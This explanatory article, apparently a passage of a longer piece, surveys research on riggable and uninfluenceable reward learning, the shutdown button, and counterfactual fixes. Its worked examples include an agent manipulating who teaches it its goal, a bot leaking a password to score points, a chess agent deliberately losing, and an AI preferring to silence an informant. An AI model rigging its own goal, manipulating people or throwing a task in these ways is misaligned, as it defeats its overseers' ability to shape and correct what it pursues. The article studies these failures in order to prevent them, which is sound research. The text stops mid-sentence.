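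| Learned reward function | A, heads | A, tails | B, heads | B, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁, after A and heads | **1** | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| R₂, after A and tails | 23 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| R₃, after B and heads | 12 | 12 | **10** | −10 |
| R₄, after B and tails | 12 | 12 | −10 | **10** |

R₁ and R₂ have the same average as R₃ and R₄, which is 12 for either outcome of A and 0 for either outcome of B, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent chooses B, which is worth 10 to it, over A, which is worth 1, even though all four reward functions rank both outcomes of A above both outcomes of B. An unriggable process fixes only the average goal, and this agent gains by choosing which pair of goals makes up that average. The proposition holds without restriction for uninfluenceable processes, in which the agent's actions have no effect on the right goal in any environment.

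### What relabelling shows

Riggable processes don't always lead to sacrifice. In the original parent example, without the penalty, banking is worth 10 whomever the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues therefore prove a result about what could happen if the goals were different. A *relabelling* replaces each reward function with another and leaves the rest of the learning process unchanged. The answers "banker" and "doctor" still lead to two different goals, but those goals may now reward something else. The replacement must preserve weighted averages, so that it can't make an unriggable process riggable.

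*Theorem 7.* A learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the value-maximising policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

To prove that a riggable process has such a relabelling, Armstrong and colleagues construct one. Somewhere in the agent's possible histories, two actions lead to different expected goals. They take the latest such point, so that nothing the agent does afterwards can shift the expected goal any further. They then choose new reward functions that depend only on which of the two actions the agent takes there. Every new reward function gives one point more for the second action than for the first. But the first action leads to a much more generous goal. For the child, the new goals are:

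| New goal | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| After the answer "banker" | **1** | 2 |
| After the answer "doctor" | −1 | **0** |

Under either goal, asking the father earns one point more than asking the mother. The child still asks the mother, because that earns 1 under the goal she assigns, while asking the father earns 0 under the goal he assigns. Any other action that might be available then also earns 0.

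The other direction of the theorem follows from Proposition 6, so it needs the same restriction on the reward functions. If a process is unriggable, so are all its relabellings, and none of them leads to sacrifice. The construction may also violate the paper's definition of a relabelling, which requires different reward functions to stay different. The new reward functions all have the form "x for the first action, x + 1 for the second", so if the process started with many goals, several of them may become identical.

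The version with the penalty is a relabelling of the original example in which R_B goes from 10 for either parent to 9 and 10, and R_D goes from 1 for either parent to 0 and 1. This modest change to the goals turned harmless rigging into certain loss. In other cases, the goals required for such a loss might be nothing like the ones the designers have in mind. When designers want an agent to learn, they usually don't yet know which goals it will end up with, so the theorem gives them a reason not to rely on a riggable process. It does not imply that a particular agent will sacrifice anything. To find that out, designers would have to work out the best policy for the actual goals, as Armstrong and colleagues do in gridworld experiments with the same family.

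### The robot that gives away the password

A small increase in an agent's abilities can make its learning process riggable. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that is supposed to ask users for a secret password but has an incentive to tell them the password.

In one example, a bot controls access to a private section of a forum. It earns a point for each authorized user it admits, and it treats the correct password as proof of authorization. If 10 out of 100 users know the password and the bot can send only the message "please enter the password", it learns which users know it, admits those 10 and earns 10 points. Sending the message doesn't change who already knew the password.

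If the bot can write any message it likes, it can send the password to all 100 users, ask them to type it in, and earn 100 points. For each user, the possible goals are "admit" and "refuse". The bot's message raises the average probability of "admit" from 10% to 100%, so the process is riggable.

The bot doesn't have to deceive anyone or interfere with the password check. Every user types the correct password, so an audit of the entries would find nothing wrong. The designers wanted to know who had a right to enter, and a password is evidence of that only while the bot keeps it secret.

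### The shutdown button as a learning process

The definition also covers a button that switches an agent between two utility functions. Armstrong and O'Rourke list powering an agent off and changing its reward function as events whose probability people may not want it to manipulate. To describe the button as a learning process, let ρ give probability 1 to U_S after any history that contains a press, and probability 1 to U_N after any other. If a policy leads to a press with probability P, the expected goal is

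(1 − P) · U_N + P · U_S.

Since U_N and U_S differ, the process is riggable whenever the agent can change P. In the numerical button example, the agent expects an even mixture of the two utilities if it leaves the button alone, a mixture that is 90% U_N if it prevents a press, and one that is 90% U_S if it causes a press. The value formula gives the same expected utilities as the naive design.

A riggable process lets the agent shift its goal but doesn't necessarily give it a reason to. At a shutdown payoff of 10, the agent could still change the chance of a press, but it preferred to leave the button alone. *Rigged reward learning*, a forum post with an earlier version of the definition, describes a domestic robot with a switch that lets a person choose between tidying and cooking. Suppose the person is equally likely to choose either task, cooking is worth 10 if the switch is set to "cook",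 tidying is worth 6 if it is set to "tidy", and doing the wrong task is worth nothing.

A robot that starts cooking without learning the person's choice has an expected reward of 5. If it waits for the choice, its expected reward is 8. If it sets the switch to "cook" itself, or talks the person into choosing that, it gets 10. Learning is worth 3 units and rigging adds another 2. If the tasks were worth 8 each, the robot would still gain by learning which one to do, but rigging the choice would add nothing. The child can't do anything useful with the parent's answer, so the child's whole gain comes from rigging.

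A balancing payment removes the agent's reason to manipulate the button but not its ability to do so. After a press, the agent's goal becomes U_S plus the payment, which has the same expected value as U_N but is still a different function. The agent can therefore shift its expected goal by influencing the button, so the process remains riggable. An unriggable process would keep that expected goal the same whatever the agent did, whereas indifference only equalises the agent's expected score.

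Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process people can modify while it runs will be riggable. Learning from the button is riggable, for example, because people are supposed to press it when the agent behaves badly, so the chance of a press has to depend on the agent's policy. If the chance were the same however the agent behaved, the process would be unriggable, but the button would no longer be a response to bad behaviour. That would be a serious loss for anyone who wants a correctable agent, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to change later, though they do not say how to measure how close a process is to being unriggable.

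### When a fixed goal rewards the same behaviour

An agent with a riggable learning process behaves exactly like some agent that has a fixed goal and learns nothing. The inner sum in the value formula is itself a reward function:

R^ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h).

For the child who is penalised for asking the mother, R^ρ gives 9 for asking her and 1 for asking the father. A second child who had R^ρ as a fixed goal from the beginning would also ask the mother. But this child's learning process would be unriggable, because it always returns the same reward function. Asking the mother would also involve no sacrifice, because R^ρ is the only candidate goal and gives more reward for asking her.

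Armstrong and colleagues accept that nobody can tell from R^ρ whether the process behind it is riggable. They say their paper is about bad learning processes, not flawed behaviour or reward functions. The definition therefore matters only if the designers regard R_B and R_D as serious candidates for what the child should want, and the parents' answers as evidence about which is right. Sometimes people intend a mixed goal. A surgical robot might be meant to operate on patients who consent and leave the others alone. It then has a reason to persuade patients to consent, which may be welcome if it explains the benefits honestly but is plainly unwelcome if it frightens them. The robot has the same incentive whether consent is evidence about the goal or part of the goal.

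Holtman raises a related objection in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*. In Holtman's example, the learning process always returns a reward function that measures how much the human teacher smiles. The agent can't influence which reward function it gets, so the process is unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. Holtman thinks this line of mathematics is probably a dead end unless it adds constraints that treat the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment. The example is consistent with the theorems, which concern how an agent gets its goal, but it shows that an unriggable process can leave people just as exposed to manipulation if the goal rewards their reactions.

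## Learning that cannot be pushed but can still be influenced

Under an unriggable learning process, the agent's expected goal is the same whatever the agent does, but the agent may still be able to change which goal it gets in a particular case. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines which reward function is right, and the agent's history only reveals which environment it is in.

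### From environments to goals

The formal definition needs a second rule, η, alongside the learning process ρ. Where ρ goes from histories to reward functions, η goes from environments to reward functions, and P(R | η, μ) is the probability that R is the right one in environment μ. The agent never observes μ directly, but its prior ξ and its history h give it a probability for each environment. The process ρ is uninfluenceable if there is some η that reproduces it for every complete history:

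P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

The agent's actions affect only the last factor, by determining what evidence it sees. Similarly, a geologist's choice of where to drill affects how much they learn about an oil field, but not where the oil is.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose the agent has reached a partial history h′ and follows policy π from there. The probability it can expect to give R at the end is

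Σₕ P(h | h′, π, ξ) · P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · [Σₕ P(h | h′, π, ξ) · P(μ | h, ξ)].

The bracketed term is the average of the agent's possible future beliefs about μ. This average equals the agent's present belief, P(μ | h′, ξ), by conservation of expected evidence. The expression therefore reduces to Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h′, ξ), which does not contain π.

The proof shows that the expected probability of each reward function is constant. This is slightly stronger than unriggability, which requires only that the weighted average of the reward functions be constant. The stronger condition excludes cases like the earlier one with four reward functions, where the agent gained by choosing between two pairs of goals with the same average.

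### Parents who agree and parents who may not

Two of the child's possible beliefs make the process unriggable, but only one, certainty that the parents agree, also makes it uninfluenceable. Under that belief, η can assign R_B to the environment where both parents say "banker" and R_D to the one where both say "doctor", and the child can find out which environment they are in by asking either parent.

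If all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the process is influenceable. To show this, we assume that a suitable η exists and consider the family where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor".

- If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", two environments remain, equally likely: this family and the one where both parents say "banker". The child is now certain of R_B. The probability of R_B must therefore average 1 over the two environments, and since no probability exceeds 1, it must be 1 in both.
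- If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", this family and the one where both say "doctor" remain. By the same reasoning, the probability of R_D must be 1 in both.

So R_B and R_D would both have to be correct with certainty in the same family, which is impossible. No fact about that family determines the child's career, because the answer depends on whom the child asks.

Ryan Carey's comment on Armstrong's comparison of formalisms likens unriggability to a zero average treatment effect. Carey guesses that uninfluenceability corresponds to a zero *individual* effect, meaning that the choice of parent would make no difference in any family.

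### Cheap answers

An agent can use this freedom to pick the source of answers that is easiest to consult. In *Reward function learning the learning process* (2018), a household robot learns whether to cook or wash by asking either an adult or an infant, and it adopts the first answer it hears. The infant answers at random. The robot also has no idea what the adult will say, so whichever one it asks, it expects even odds of being told to cook or wash, and the process is unriggable. The robot asks the infant because the infant is closer.

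Suppose, for illustration, that the assigned task earns 10 points, the other task earns nothing, and the longer walk to the adult loses 1 point. The robot then values asking the infant at 10 points and asking the adult at 9. If the adult's wishes determine the right task, asking the infant is worth only 5 points on average, because the infant names that task half the time.

*Uninfluenceable agents* (2017) describes an agent that can either wait for a person to confirm its reward function or pick one at random. The paper traces this kind of influence on learning to agents that randomise their goals when real learning is slow or incomplete.

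*Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016) lists five things an AI could do if its goal depends on people's answers: not ask, ask casually, ask emphatically, build a robot that rewires people at random to answer one way or the other, or build a robot that predicts people's answers and rewires them to say the opposite. If both answers are equally likely at the start, all five leave the expected goal unchanged. In the last case, the AI must not learn the original answer itself. If it did, it could have people rewired only when their answer didn't suit it, which would make the process riggable.

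### Throwing a chess game

Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which an agent reverses its goal. The agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides both its side and its goal. On heads, it plays white with reward function R_white, which is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays black with R_black = 1 − R_white. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two goals but not the sides.

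Losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Suppose no game ends in a draw, and the agent wins half its games when it plays to win but loses 99% of them when it plays to lose.

| Action before the toss | Goal on heads (plays white) | Goal on tails (plays black) | Chance of R_white | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | White wins | Black wins | ½ | 0.50 |
| Swap the goals | Black wins | White wins | ½ | **0.99** |

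The agent swaps the goals and then deliberately loses the game, whichever side it plays. The process is unriggable because each goal still comes up half the time.

The swap doesn't show up in the average goal. R_white and R_black always add up to 1, so an even mixture of them is worth ½ whoever wins, and both actions lead to that mixture. However, the agent's reward in each game depends on the goal it has and the side it plays in that game. Unriggability limits how often each goal comes up, but not which goal goes with which side.

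*Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* (2014) described the same gap earlier. An AI thinks it equally likely that it should produce cake or death. One task is easy and always succeeds, while the other is hard and succeeds one time in ten, but the AI doesn't know which is which. If it picks a task at random, its expected utility is 0.275. Then someone it trusts tells it that the right task is the hard one. It still considers both goals equally likely, but it can now expect at most 0.1, even if it learns everything else. According to the post, the AI would rather have silenced the speaker, and a rule that protects only the odds of each goal gives it no reason not to do so.

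A commenter objected that this is just bad news, and that a normal reasoner doesn't gain by avoiding bad news. The commenter is right about uninfluenceable processes. If the AI thinks the speaker is equally likely to say "hard" or "easy", listening leaves it with 0.05 in one case and 0.5 in the other before it learns anything more, and these average 0.275 again. The reply was that an AI with changeable values might gain by avoiding statements that mix goals and facts, unless its designers ensure that it can't.

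The post proposes extending the conservation rule to every combination of goals and facts outside the agent's control. In the chess example, this forbids the swap, because the combination "the coin lands heads and the agent wants white to win" has a probability of ½ if the agent does nothing and 0 if it swaps. The post says that the extended rule seemed sufficient, but adds that the earlier rule had seemed sufficient too.

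### An uninfluenceable equivalent

The two conditions differ, but Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse in their Theorem 4. This theorem is unrelated to Soares and colleagues' Theorem 4.

*Theorem 4 (learning processes).* For every unriggable process ρ with prior ξ, there is an uninfluenceable process ρ′, with its own set of environments and its own prior ξ′, such that:

- after every history and action, each observation has the same probability under ξ′ as under ξ;
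- after every complete history h, both processes give the same average reward function e(h).

The new set can always consist of all deterministic environments, meaning those that leave nothing to chance once the agent has chosen its actions.

The proof constructs a goal for each environment by adding up the changes that the environment's answers would make. The child with four equally likely families starts from ½R_B + ½R_D. Hearing "banker" from either parent would add ½R_B − ½R_D, giving R_B. Hearing "doctor" would add ½R_D − ½R_B, giving R_D. The construction adds the changes for both parents' answers, although the child asks only one parent.

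| Mother's answer, father's answer | Goal from the construction | Another goal that works |
|---|---|---|
| Banker, banker | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D | 2R_B |
| Banker, doctor | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 0 |
| Doctor, banker | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 0 |
| Doctor, doctor | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B | 2R_D |

To check this, suppose the child asks the mother and hears "banker". Only the top two rows remain possible, and they are equally likely. Their average is ½(3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D) + ½(1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D) = R_B, as it should be. The father's answer doesn't affect the average because the child still thinks both of his possible answers are equally likely, so the changes they would make cancel.

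The drawback is that the constructed goals are ones nobody had in mind. When both parents favour banking, the constructed goal penalises the child for succeeding as a doctor. The goals in the last column avoid negative weights, but they leave the child with nothing to care about if the parents disagree. Some distortion of this kind is unavoidable as long as the four families stay equally likely, because the earlier contradiction would return if every family's goal were an ordinary mixture of R_B and R_D, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

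Sometimes the construction has to distort the environments as well. In a variant, the parents write down their answers, and the child picks a parent and then sees both answers. The child then knows which family they are in, which leaves no uncertainty to average over. In the family with the banker mother and the doctor father, the goal would have to be R_B if the child picked the mother and R_D if they picked the father. Armstrong and colleagues solve this by adding twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. All sixteen environments are equally likely, and the impossible ones cancel out so that every observation keeps its correct probability. If the child picks the father and sees "banker" twice, four environments remain, three of them impossible, and their goals average to R_B.

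### Why the equivalent agent behaves no better

A policy's value depends only on how likely it makes each history and on the score the average reward function e(h) gives that history. Both stay the same under Theorem 4, so no policy's value changes and the best policy stays the same.

*Probabilities weights sums pretty much the same for reward* (2020) explains why the average is enough. If an agent won't learn anything more about which reward function is right, giving one a 50% probability has the same effect as giving it a 50% weight. With banking worth 10 and medicine worth 1, an even chance of R_B or R_D is worth 5.5. The two strange goals, 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D and 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B, are worth 14.5 and −3.5, so an even chance of those is also worth 5.5.

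*Reward function learning the learning process* points out that this kind of averaging also lets an agent with an unriggable learning process learn step by step with Q-learning. For example, a robot that gives even odds to cooking and washing as its goal can credit itself with half a point as soon as it makes a pizza, because the pizza will eventually count for one point or none with equal probability. If the robot had a lever that set its own goal, half a point would be wrong, because the robot could make the pizza and then pull the lever to make it count in full.

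But an uninfluenceable equivalent of a badly behaved agent behaves just as badly. The chess agent has such an equivalent, which also throws the game. Armstrong and colleagues do not work out this equivalent, but one version is simple. Suppose a hidden fact determines, with even odds, which colour ought to win. If the agent does nothing before the toss, the coin lands heads when white ought to win and tails when black ought to. If the agent takes the swap action, the coin lands the other way round. In both cases, the agent sees a fair coin and ends up with the same goal after every history as in the original game.

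In this version, the agent can't change which colour ought to win, and the coin only helps it find out. Its action before the toss now determines which side it plays. Taking the swap action ensures that it plays the colour that ought to lose, so it only has to lose on purpose. This satisfies the definition of uninfluenceable, but it relies on a coin whose result depends on the agent's earlier action, unlike a real coin's.

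The example supports a worry that Holtman raised in the comments on *Learning and manipulating learning*. If an agent can plainly influence its reward function in reality, a prior that makes the process uninfluenceable may contain strange assumptions about the environment, with unsafe or wasteful results. Holtman had looked for a small example that showed this clearly but hadn't found one. Theorem 4 is best read as a result about two descriptions of the same behaviour. It doesn't show designers how to repair an agent. A designer who wants the protection that "uninfluenceable" suggests needs to check whether the environments in the proof could exist.

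### What a diary does to even odds

Armstrong's 2021 post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives another reason not to settle for a process that is unriggable but influenceable. In the parent example, the process is unriggable only if the mother choosing banker and the father choosing doctor is exactly as likely as the reverse. Nothing keeps those probabilities equal. If the child finds one parent's diary, the probabilities will probably become unequal, and the process will then be riggable.

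The post contains no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the child starts with all four families equally likely and finds the mother's diary, which predicts her answer correctly 80% of the time. If the diary suggests "banker", the probability that only the mother would say "banker" is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and the probability that only the father would is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Asking the mother now leads on average to 0.8R_B + 0.2R_D, while asking the father still leads to an even mixture. The process is now riggable, and the child can exploit the diary just as they could exploit overhearing the mother on the phone.

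For comparison, the post describes an uninfluenceable equivalent with a ghost. The ghost has its own opinion about the child's career. Once the child has chosen a parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, every question and answer has the same probability as before. This equivalent needs no negative weights, because it changes the environments and leaves the goals alone. Suppose the child finds the ghost's diary, which is also right 80% of the time:

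| | Diary suggests "banker": ask mother / ask father | Diary suggests "doctor": ask mother / ask father | Average value if the child chooses the better parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parents, mother's diary | **8.2** / 5.5 | 2.8 / **5.5** | 6.85 |
| One ghost, ghost's diary | 8.2 / 8.2 | 2.8 / 2.8 | 5.5 |

Without a diary, both versions are worth 5.5 to the child. The mother's diary adds 1.35, only because it helps the child choose a convenient goal. The ghost's diary changes what the child expects to hear but gives them nothing to exploit, because both parents' answers have the same cause. The same would be true if the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand.

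The chess example is equally fragile. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the agent has a 51% chance of ending up wanting white to win if it does nothing and a 49% chance if it swaps, so the process is riggable. The process is also riggable if the agent gets any hint of how the coin will land before it decides whether to swap.

If the child learns only that the parents disagree, the process stays unriggable, because both kinds of disagreement are still equally likely. The post accordingly says only that true information tends to break such a process. Strictly speaking, if the diary was there for the child to find, the process was never unriggable. The argument is about the designers' model. They may prove that a process is unriggable for the observations they thought of, but a source of information they left out can invalidate the proof. An uninfluenceable process stays uninfluenceable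 when such sources are added, as long as the fact it depends on really is beyond the agent's reach.

### Finding a fact to learn

A process can be uninfluenceable and still learn the wrong thing. *Reward function learning the learning process* gives the examples of "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" and "ask the infant", where the infant's answer is a fixed fact and the robot ignores the adult. A process that never learns anything is also uninfluenceable. Even a sensible choice such as "what the mother would say" needs definitions of "mother" and "say" that an agent cannot stretch. Armstrong and colleagues warn that this may require solving the *symbol grounding problem*, the general problem of tying symbols to things in the world.

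Designers may also lack a suitable fact for the agent to learn. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable agents*, one reader describes an optimistic and a pessimistic view. On the optimistic view, people's true values are already a fact when the agent starts, as methods like cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assume, and the agent only has to uncover them. On the pessimistic view, people work out their deepest values by reflecting over time, so there is nothing definite to uncover at the start. Another reader replies that the values must already be implicit in how a person's brain works, because otherwise the person would have no reason to care where the reflection led.

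The first reader answered by separating two kinds of value. Whether someone is having a nice time, or is in control of their AI system, may well be settled when the agent starts, but how the universe should be in the long run probably isn't, at least not in enough detail to act on. If that is right, an uninfluenceable process could learn modest, present-day preferences. To learn long-run ones, it would need a specified process of reflection that defines the answer, and the designers would have to prevent the agent from influencing that process too.

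## Making the learned reward independent of the agent's actions

An agent told to maximise whatever reward function an envelope will contain in an hour can write that function itself, which it could not do if the function had been written an hour ago. Armstrong and colleagues remove this opportunity with a third instruction, to maximise the reward function that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message is not evidence of what a person would have written.

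The same change works for any reward-learning process. The designers choose a *default policy*, a fixed policy that the agent doesn't optimise, and set the goal to whatever the original process would have returned if the agent had followed the default policy. In the envelope example, the default policy is to stay off. The default policy determines only the goal, which the agent can pursue in any way.

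### From a default policy to a goal

In each environment μ, the default policy π₀ makes some complete histories more likely than others, and the original process ρ gives every reward function a probability after each history. Averaging over the histories gives

P(R | η₀, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ).

The rule η₀ depends only on the environment, as the definition of an uninfluenceable process requires. As in any such process, the agent weights the environments by their probability given its actual history, so its actual actions affect its goal only through the evidence they provide.

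Suppose the child's default policy is to ask the mother. If she would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child's goal is R_B whichever parent the child actually asks. The father's answer matters only as evidence of what the mother would have said. If all four pairs of answers are equally likely, his answer is no evidence of hers, and a child who asks him has an even mixture of the two goals.

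The construction also stops the chess player from swapping its goals, if its default policy is to do nothing before the toss. Under that policy, it would have wanted white to win after heads, so it wants white to win after heads even if it took the swap action. But this depends on which of two descriptions of the coin the designers use, even though both make identical predictions about it. If they treat the result as a hidden fact about the environment, the agent discovers it and plays to win. If they treat the toss as a chance event inside a single environment, the formula averages over both results. The agent's goal is then half "white wins" and half "black wins" however the coin lands. That goal is worth ½ whoever wins, so the agent has no reason to play well.

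### The grid with two parents

Armstrong and colleagues tried the construction on a grid four squares wide and three high:

| | Money | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Father** | **Start** | | **Mother** |
| | Stethoscope | | |

The agent moves one square at a time and asks a parent by entering that parent's square. The banker reward function, R_B, gives 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor reward function, R_D, gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both subtract 0.1 per step. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object, walks into a wall, or takes ten steps. The first parent it asks determines its goal, and if it asks neither, each reward function keeps a probability of ½.

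The standard agent maximises its expected reward under this process. The counterfactual agent's default policy is "east, east, east", which leads to the mother and then into the wall, so the agent's goal is always the one the mother would name.

Both agents learned by Q-learning, with a table covering 36 states: twelve squares, each combined with certainty about R_B, certainty about R_D or an even split. They acted at random 10% of the time, and the nth update of any entry in the table had a learning rate of 1/n. The researchers ran the training 1,000 times for each setup and averaged the values the agents learned. The best policies and their values are:

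| Belief about the parents | Standard agent | Nominal value | True value | Counterfactual agent | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | **9.9** |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | **0.9** |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys | **5.0** |
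| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 |

The nominal value is what the agent expects under its own learning process. The true value uses the reward function that the mother's answer selects, because the default policy goes to her.

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent can predict her answer but still goes to ask her, because the answer counts only once it has asked. This takes five steps instead of one and lowers its reward by 0.4 under both reward functions (9.5 instead of 9.9 under R_B, and −0.5 instead of −0.1 under R_D), so it is a small case of sacrificing reward with certainty.

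When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent does not ask either of them. While its goal is unsettled, the money counts for half its full value of 10, and going straight to the money yields 4.9. If the agent asked the father, the best it could do would be to get the stethoscope, which yields 0.7 after three steps.

When all four pairs are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects 9.7 or 0.7, depending on his answer, for an average of 5.2. But in half the families the mother disagrees with him, so the agent fetches the wrong object and actually earns −0.3. Its true average is ½ · 5.2 + ½ · (−0.3) = 2.45. The counterfactual agent takes two more steps to reach the mother and averages 5.0.

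That last gap depends on the designers' choice of the mother. If the default policy had gone to the father, the standard agent would have earned its full 5.2, and both agents would have behaved alike. The standard agent's refusal to ask is stronger evidence against the standard learning process, because both parents would have given the same answer and the agent avoided hearing it.

The counterfactual agent has only a slight reason to ask anybody. If it took the money without asking, it would earn 4.9 on average, 0.1 less than by asking the mother. If she stood one square further away, asking would earn 4.8 and the agent wouldn't ask. An uninfluenceable process removes the incentive to distort the answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will seek one. The experiment also doesn't show whether an agent could work out the counterfactual for itself, because the researchers built in the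 rule that the mother's answer counts.

### Compensating with a reward function

Armstrong and colleagues give a second repair, which makes a riggable process unriggable. It adds a reward function that keeps the expected reward function constant whatever the agent does, whereas a balancing term adds a number that keeps the agent's expected score constant.

Suppose the agent has reached history h and takes action a. Let e(hao) be the goal the original process would lead to on average if the agent then observed o and followed the default policy from there. Let ē(h) be the same average at h, including any compensation already in place. The compensation is

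T(ha) = ē(h) − Σₒ P(o | ha, ξ) · e(hao),

and the repair adds T(ha) to every reward function that the original process might return after that action. The agent's expected goal after acting is then the same as before, whichever action it chose. The designers repeat the calculation at every step.

A household robot can illustrate the paper's abstract example. The robot can commit to tidying, which makes R_tidy its goal, or it can ask a person, who is equally likely to say "tidy" or "cook". Its default policy is to commit without asking, so its expected goal at the start is R_tidy. Asking would shift this to ½R_tidy + ½R_cook, so the compensation for asking is ½R_tidy − ½R_cook.

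| The person's answer | Original goal | Goal after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Tidy" | R_tidy | 3/2 R_tidy − 1/2 R_cook |
| "Cook" | R_cook | 1/2 R_tidy + 1/2 R_cook |

The two repaired goals average to R_tidy, as required. But the goal after the answer "tidy" gives cooking a negative weight, so it penalises the robot for successful cooking and is not a mixture of the original goals. This happens because the expected goal started at pure tidying, one end of the range. The answer "cook" moves the goal towards cooking, so the answer "tidy" has to move it beyond pure tidying to keep the average unchanged. In general, the weights in a repaired goal add up to 1, but some can be negative.

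The second row would bother a user more. Suppose tidying is worth 10 under R_tidy, cooking is worth 6 under R_cook, and each task is worth nothing under the other reward function. A person who says "cook" gets a robot that values tidying at 5 and cooking at 3, so it tidies. If the default policy were to ask, the compensation for asking would be zero, and each answer would give the robot the reward function for the task the person named. A robot that committed itself without asking would get the even mixture of the two reward functions.

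This repair guarantees only that the process is unriggable. In the chess game, each goal already comes up half the time whether or not the agent swaps them, so the compensation is zero and the agent still loses on purpose.

### Who chooses the default policy?

The designers have to choose the default policy before the agent starts work. Everitt and colleagues want a policy with minimal influence on the feedback, because what people say may then be a good guide to what they want when nobody has manipulated them. But a policy that leaves people alone may never collect their answers. Staying off works for the envelope because a person will write something anyway. On the grid, an agent that stood still would ask neither parent. If standing still were the default policy, the goal would be an even mixture in every family, and the counterfactual agent would go for the money even when both parents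 would say "doctor".

So the default policy has to ask questions, and the designers have to decide whom it asks and how. This is still better than letting the agent decide, because the designers gain nothing from an easy goal. The default policy doesn't have to be good at the task. For the wristband robot, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a default policy of checking every guest's ID, which would lose the robot a point per guest if it actually followed that policy.

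How much the choice of default policy matters depends on what the agent is learning. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, Armstrong suggests that narrow preferences are the same in many counterfactual situations, while ambitious preferences about the long-run future depend heavily on the details. For example, most default policies would probably reveal that someone likes a clean kitchen, but that person's views on the distant future may depend on who asks, the order of the questions and how much thought the person has given them.

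People's preferences also change while a system is in use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers judging a system by the preferences its users would have developed if it had done nothing. This avoids holding people to their initial preferences forever, but it gives up the chance for the system to help them develop better preferences than they would have reached alone, which would be a serious loss for a tutor or a therapy chatbot. The paper also acknowledges that "doing nothing" can be hard to define in practice.

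*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) proposes a method that forecasts the effects of individual learning updates and filters them, without needing a safe reference policy. In the paper's tests, this method reached the best possible returns, while methods that kept the agent close to a trusted policy often could not both avoid reward hacking and learn the best behaviour. The method builds on judging changes by the agent's current reward, so it presumably needs a reasonable initial objective.

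### Finding out what would have happened

Everitt and colleagues expect that an agent can learn what its reward function would have been, provided the feedback comes from mechanisms that work the same way in the real and the counterfactual world. They see this as an advantage over inferring people's true preferences directly, which requires designers to specify how feedback relates to preferences.

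But experience can't always settle the matter. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, describes environments that no single agent can tell apart but that would give different results to several agents sharing the same environment. The parents and the ghost from the diary example are one such case. A child who can ask only one question gets each answer half the time, whether the parents have independent opinions or a ghost speaks through whichever one is asked. Two children who asked different parents in the same family would notice the difference, because the ghost would always give them the same answer and independent parents would disagree half the time.

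The two models give different goals for a child whose default policy is to ask the mother but who actually asked the father and heard "banker". With the ghost, the mother would certainly have said "banker" too, so the goal is R_B. With independent parents, the goal is still an even mixture. Asking one question in each of a thousand families wouldn't show which model is right. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) describes the general problem that, when chance affects what happens next, several causal models can fit the same experimental results but imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular case.

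In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) meet the same obstacle in a more general version of the construction. They mark some parts of the world as *delicate*, such as a user's preferences or the stored reward function. When the agent evaluates an action, it assumes that the delicate parts will develop as they would have under a default policy, so it gains nothing by changing them. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects needed for this calculation. Extra assumptions can identify them, and these are easier to justify in a simulator. Ideally, the designers simulate a trustworthy default policy. Otherwise, they can assume that the delicate parts change by themselves according to some rule, or that they stay fixed.

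In a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, all three approaches slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They worked about equally well, though simulating a random recommender as the default policy did slightly better. Some drift remained, and even purely random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences therefore doesn't prevent a system from changing those preferences as a side effect.

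Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested whether past data are enough to estimate the counterfactual. They trained a model on 7,500 short interaction records from simulated users and had it predict how preferences would develop under a random recommender, which had not produced those records. On average, the predictions resembled the real development. The researchers then scored other recommenders by how much users would have valued the chosen items if they had the preferences that random recommendations would have given them:

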